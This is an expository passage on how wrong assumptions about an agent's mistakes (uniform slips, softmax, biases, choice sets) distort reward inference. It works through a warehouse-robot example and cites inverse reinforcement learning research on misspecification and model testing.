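All four steps came from a single bad decision. If B starts one trip in ten with four steps in the wrong direction, whichever shelf it wants, these steps shift the odds against the east shelf by a factor of only nine. The first step back east is then enough to restore A's belief.

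Raising ε is a poor remedy. To make the four steps multiply the odds by only nine, A would have to assume ε = 0.87, and an ordinary step would then multiply the odds by only 1.7. A would avoid a false conclusion about B's detour but would learn almost nothing from the rest of B's path.

People also repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who has three routes to work and takes a longer one four days in a row. A model with independent noise predicts the shortest route on the fifth day as confidently as on the first. In a slip model with ε = 0.1, the chance that the person takes that longer route stays at 3.3%. But if A had started with a 1% chance that the person always takes it out of habit, the four days would have raised the chance of a habit to 99.99%.

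Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply softmax noise to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · expected payoff of π)

The person in effect draws one policy at the start and keeps it. A policy that goes the wrong way round an obstacle is fairly probable if the detour reduces the person's reward only slightly, and after seeing the person go that way, the observer expects them to do it again. Because there are too many policies to list, Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them and to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

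This was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked together in three kitchens. Ordinary softmax predicted the players' moves no better than chance in any kitchen. The distribution over policies predicted them nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other human players, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. In another test, with a simulated human partner, cooks trained with the distribution over policies did better than cooks trained with ordinary softmax.

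A slip model with a badly wrong ε predicts behaviour poorly but can still rank the goals correctly. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore draw too strong a general rule when they conclude that if softmax can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, an observer can't use it to infer the right reward either. But their result shows that the independence assumption can fail badly for people, even in a simple cooking game.

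### When a small modelling error stays small

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers in this field have tried to prove how much a wrong model of the agent can distort the inferred reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result.

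The error in the model is measured by the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and assumed probabilities of the agent's actions. For example, if B's true ε is 0.2 and A assumes 0.1, the divergence is about 0.034 per step. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

An arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to an error in the inferred reward of more than half the maximum possible. The proof needs continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. It constructs an agent that behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but strongly favours a tiny range of actions around each action in the data. These ranges are so narrow that the divergence between the agent and the model stays near zero, yet they determine what the observer infers. A robot with five possible moves has no such ranges. Hong and colleagues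 consider this agent unlikely to occur in practice.

The encouraging result is a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence

It holds if the log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c, a condition called *strong log-concavity*. The condition fails if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is best when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

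The slip model does not meet this condition. Suppose B can stop at a near shelf or drive six cells further to another, and θ is the extra value of the far shelf, measured in steps. At ε = 0.1, B drives on with probability 0.02 if θ is below 6 and 0.92 if θ is above 6. The log-probability is flat on both sides of the jump at 6, so no positive c exists. The proof also requires a single best answer, but every θ above 6 fits the behaviour equally well. The bound therefore doesn't apply if B slips uniformly, or if A assumes B does. It also doesn't apply when A only chooses between the shelves on a list, because then there is no continuous parameter.

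Hong and colleagues' experiments gave more encouraging results than the worst case. In three small grid worlds, simulated agents either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or were too short-sighted, while the observer assumed softmax behaviour without these biases. Small errors in the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in the game Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer where the agent was trying to land a spacecraft.

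For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often underestimated gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The inferred landing site became steadily more accurate as the observer's model shifted from near-perfect play towards this imitation. All these tests had only one unknown reward parameter, and none used uniform slips, so they are weak evidence about the slip model.

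### Which wrong models still find the right goal

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked when an observer with unlimited data could be wrong about how an agent chooses its actions and still infer a reward with the right best policies. An observer who assumes softmax can do this whenever the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions are the most probable ones, but an observer who assumes perfect optimality never can.

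Data from an agent that slips uniformly can meet the softmax condition, but two details from the definition of the model matter.

| How the slipping agent behaves | Does a softmax observer find all the best actions? |
|---|---|
| Splits ties evenly and ignores its own slips when planning | Yes |
| Always breaks ties the same way | No, it misses the tied actions that the agent avoids |
| Plans for its own slips | Not always, because it may take the agent's detours for preferences |

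The cliff walker from earlier, for instance, may seem to dislike the cells near the edge.

An observer can also identify the best actions but get the rest of the reward wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes softmax is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the agent follows softmax, although the observer's β can be wrong. If the agent instead slips uniformly, as in the earlier example with actions worth 10, 9 and −100, the observer values the two worse actions equally, which could be disastrous if the best one becomes unavailable.

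In the opposite case, A assumes uniform slips and B behaves differently. The softmax theorem does not cover this case, because it requires a model that can produce every pattern of non-zero probabilities. With a fixed ε, the slip model can produce only a few patterns. For instance, when a single action is best, its probability is always 0.92 at ε = 0.1. A general lemma in the same paper implies that such a model, like one that assumes perfect optimality, tolerates no misspecification.

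This matters less for A than it seems to, because A only has to choose the best-fitting goal on its list. Under the lemma, a model is robust only if it can match the agent's long-run action frequencies exactly, and a robot with ε = 0.2 takes its planned action 84% of the time instead of 92%. In the simplest case, with one best action per goal and equal initial beliefs, A chooses the same goal at every ε.

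Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance between reward functions, based on how differently they rank policies. They criticise Hong and colleagues' measure because it gives a large distance between a reward function and its double, even though both express the same preferences, and a small distance between a reward function with tiny values and its opposite.

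Under the new measure, softmax is no longer robust to small errors in the observed behaviour. For example, if B takes the east aisle on 50.1% of trips and the west aisle otherwise, a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses its inferred preference. The proof of this covers every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. It doesn't cover the slip model, whose probabilities jump when the best action changes. But the slip model has a more basic problem under this measure, because even perfect data from a slipping agent leave much of the ranking undetermined.

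Skalse and Abate also found that a slightly wrong *discount factor* (the γ in A's value equation) can lead to a large error. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 1,000 for entering a room and loses it on leaving, in a way that cancels exactly at γ = 0.95, so the bonus doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. An observer who assumes γ = 0.94 will find that about 10 points don't cancel, which may be more than any of the agent's real preferences. A small error in the observer's model of how actions change the world can cause a similarly large one, but a wrong β is still harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this is typical, because almost any smooth model of behaviour has to depend on the overall scale of the rewards.

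Hong and colleagues had derived a bound showing that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward. The two results are compatible because they assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out bonuses that cancel. The warehouse is closer to their case. If each candidate reward is attached to a single shelf, the quickest route is best at any discount factor, so A can't make this mistake. In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate make the same point about rewards for a single event.

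### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

Biases such as short-sightedness harm reward inference more than a wrong noise level does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with various biases in 20 random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. They scored an observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward, so lower is better. An observer that ignores the agent's behaviour and keeps a uniform belief scores ln 64 ≈ 4.2.

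When the observer treated a biased agent as a softmax agent, the observer's score could be worse than that. In one example, there is a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. A short-sighted agent takes the small reward because it can't foresee the larger one. The softmax observer wrongly infers that the two are worth nearly the same, and becomes more confident of this with each further trip.

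The warehouse detour has the same effect. If A starts with even beliefs and ignores B, its score is ln 2 ≈ 0.7. If it instead reads four steps of a bad plan as independent slips, its score is 15.3.

Chan and colleagues also found that a roughly right model of the agent's bias is often good enough. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed softmax. An observer who modelled short-sightedness as a low discount factor, when the agent looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, also did better than the softmax observer.

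Some biases even made the agent easier to understand. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so a well-informed observer learned almost nothing. One who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much it valued speed, and this gave the observer about half the information it needed. All of this evidence comes from simulated agents, so Chan and colleagues do not show how well an observer could identify real people's biases.

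### Sweeping ε and comparing decisions

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis at several values of ε and record what A would do at each. Suppose A can cross the row now or wait two steps. Crossing is safe if B is heading west, but causes a collision as bad as 50 steps of delay if B is heading east. Ignoring B's later slips, A should cross if it thinks the probability that B is heading for the east shelf is below 2/50 = 0.04. A initially considered both shelves equally likely, and B has taken two steps west.

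| ε | Belief in the east shelf | A's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | cross |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | cross |
| 0.3 | 0.006 | cross |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | cross |
| 0.7 | 0.092 | wait |

As ε rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the belief changes by a factor of more than 6,000, but the decision stays the same until ε reaches 0.56. If A assumes ε = 0.1 when the true value is 0.7, it crosses and loses 4.6 steps on average. It would lose 2 by waiting, so the wrong assumption leaves A 2.6 steps worse off on average.

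Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found a similar gap between beliefs and decisions when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper overlooks the cheaper packet of peanuts, and the robot concludes that the shopper likes paying more for flashy packaging. In simulations on four grids, such errors often changed the robot's beliefs, but the median loss in performance was zero for every type of error they tested.

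The average was less reassuring because a few cases were very bad. In one, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a safer route that ended elsewhere. As a result, the robot formed a very inaccurate belief and performed poorly. In the most extreme cases, a robot can end up believing the opposite of the truth. A sweep should therefore report the worst loss as well as the typical one.

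If the model has several noise settings, it helps to vary them together as well as separately. *MAVRL* (2026) does this for a system that learns from several kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and ratings. In one test, the system assumed nearly perfect demonstrators (β = 10) when the data came from very noisy ones (β = 0.1).

The spacing of the values also matters because results can change abruptly. The best reply in the penalty game switches at ε = 0.246, and cooperation between Mahadew and Shock's agents collapsed between δ = 0.10 and 0.15. A sweep of only 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 would show that the result changed but not where. Picking the best-fitting value for each path, as Alanqary and colleagues did, doesn't replace a sweep because it doesn't show how much the conclusion depends on the value chosen.

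### Looking for patterns in the deviations

Varying the slip rate still assumes that slips are independent, equally likely however serious they are, and as frequent at the end of the log as at the start. To test these assumptions, one can simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), an AI agent suggests which features to compare. A program then computes each feature for people's real responses and for many simulated data sets, and reports the ones that differ significantly.

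Suppose B's log covers 100 steps towards known goals and contains eight deviations. For a log this short, A can calculate the probabilities directly.

| Assumption | Pattern that would count against it | Probability if the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Slips are independent | At least three pairs of consecutive deviations | 1% |
| Slips ignore cost | At least six of the eight deviations are waits | 0.4% |
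| The rate is stable | At least six of the eight are in the second half | 13% |

(A run of four deviations contains three consecutive pairs. The second row assumes one best action per step, so that a slip is equally likely to be any of the other four.)

Consecutive deviations suggest bad plans or obstacles that A can't see. Deviations can also cluster in space, as at the awkward corner, so A should compare locations too. An excess of waits may mean that B avoids serious mistakes, in which case softmax would fit better, but B could also be giving way to people. A can tell which by comparing B's behaviour in places where the same error has different consequences, such as an open aisle and the edge of a loading dock.

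The log is too short to tell whether B's slip rate changed, because the six deviations in one half and two in the other, shown in the last row, could easily come from either a real change or chance. A longer log is particularly important if B is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumes that their policy never changes. A robot that explores less as it trains breaks this assumption, and an estimate of ε from its early log would be too high for its present behaviour.

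Each additional pattern that A tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 1% level, at least one will fail by chance about 18% of the time.

### Testing the whole model during an interaction

Bayesian updating compares the candidates on A's list, but it does not show whether all of them are wrong. If B wants a shelf not on the list, the probabilities A assigns to the listed shelves still add up to 1. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) recommends statistical tests that can reject a model outright.

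Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, describe one that they first published in 2015. It runs during the interaction:

1. After each move, A draws an imaginary move from its model of B for the same situation. It keeps one such imaginary log as a reference and, for example, 50 more for comparison.
2. A gives every log a score for how well it fits the model. One score is the average of P(move taken)/P(most likely move).
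3. The differences between the imaginary logs and the reference show how much the score varies by chance. A fits a bell-shaped curve to them, which can be lopsided because the scores are often skewed early on.
4. If the difference between B's real log and the reference would be very unusual on this curve, A rejects the model. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used a significance level of 1%.

In simulations with up to 20 possible actions and 10,000 steps, the test's accuracy was often close to 100% for agents that followed random sequences of probabilities. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds. The test failed to reject wrong models when its score compared only the overall frequency of each action, because all these agents used every action about equally often in the long run.

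The scores need similar care with the slip model. At ε = 0.1, the score in step 2 is 1 for a planned move and 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.02 for any deviation, so it only measures how many deviations B has made. With this score alone, the test would accept a robot whose eight deviations in 100 steps all happened at one corner. The test allows several scores at once, so A can add scores for the patterns in the previous section, such as consecutive deviations.

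The test can also miss errors in situations that never arise. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy got mixed results with agents that responded to the other player, because the observer's own behaviour determined which responses it saw. Accuracy improved when the observer acted at random and so saw more of their responses. In the warehouse, A won't find out how B reacts to a blocked aisle unless one is blocked. Blocking one on purpose would be useful in a trial run but would disrupt normal work.

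### Swapping in another noise model

The last check replaces the slip model with a model of a different kind of mistake. Suppose A initially considers the two shelves equally likely, and B then takes four steps west and two steps east.

| What A assumes about B's mistakes | Belief in the east shelf |
|---|---|
| Independent slips, ε = 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Softmax, β = 1, each step costs 1 | 0.018 |
| B is either faultless or entirely random | 0.5 |
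| One trip in ten starts with four wrong steps, with slips at ε = 0.1 | 0.996 |

Varying ε between 0 and 1 could not have revealed this disagreement, because the slip model favours the west shelf throughout that range. When the alternatives lead to the same decision, as they did when Khosravi and colleagues reran their airline analysis with softmax, A doesn't need to know which is right. But here, if A faces the same choice between crossing and waiting two steps, it would cross under the first two models and wait under the others.

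A may be able to settle the matter by checking logs of earlier trips to see whether B's wrong steps usually come in runs. Until A has such logs, waiting is the better choice, because waiting unnecessarily loses A two steps, whereas crossing when the last model is right would lose it almost 50 on average.
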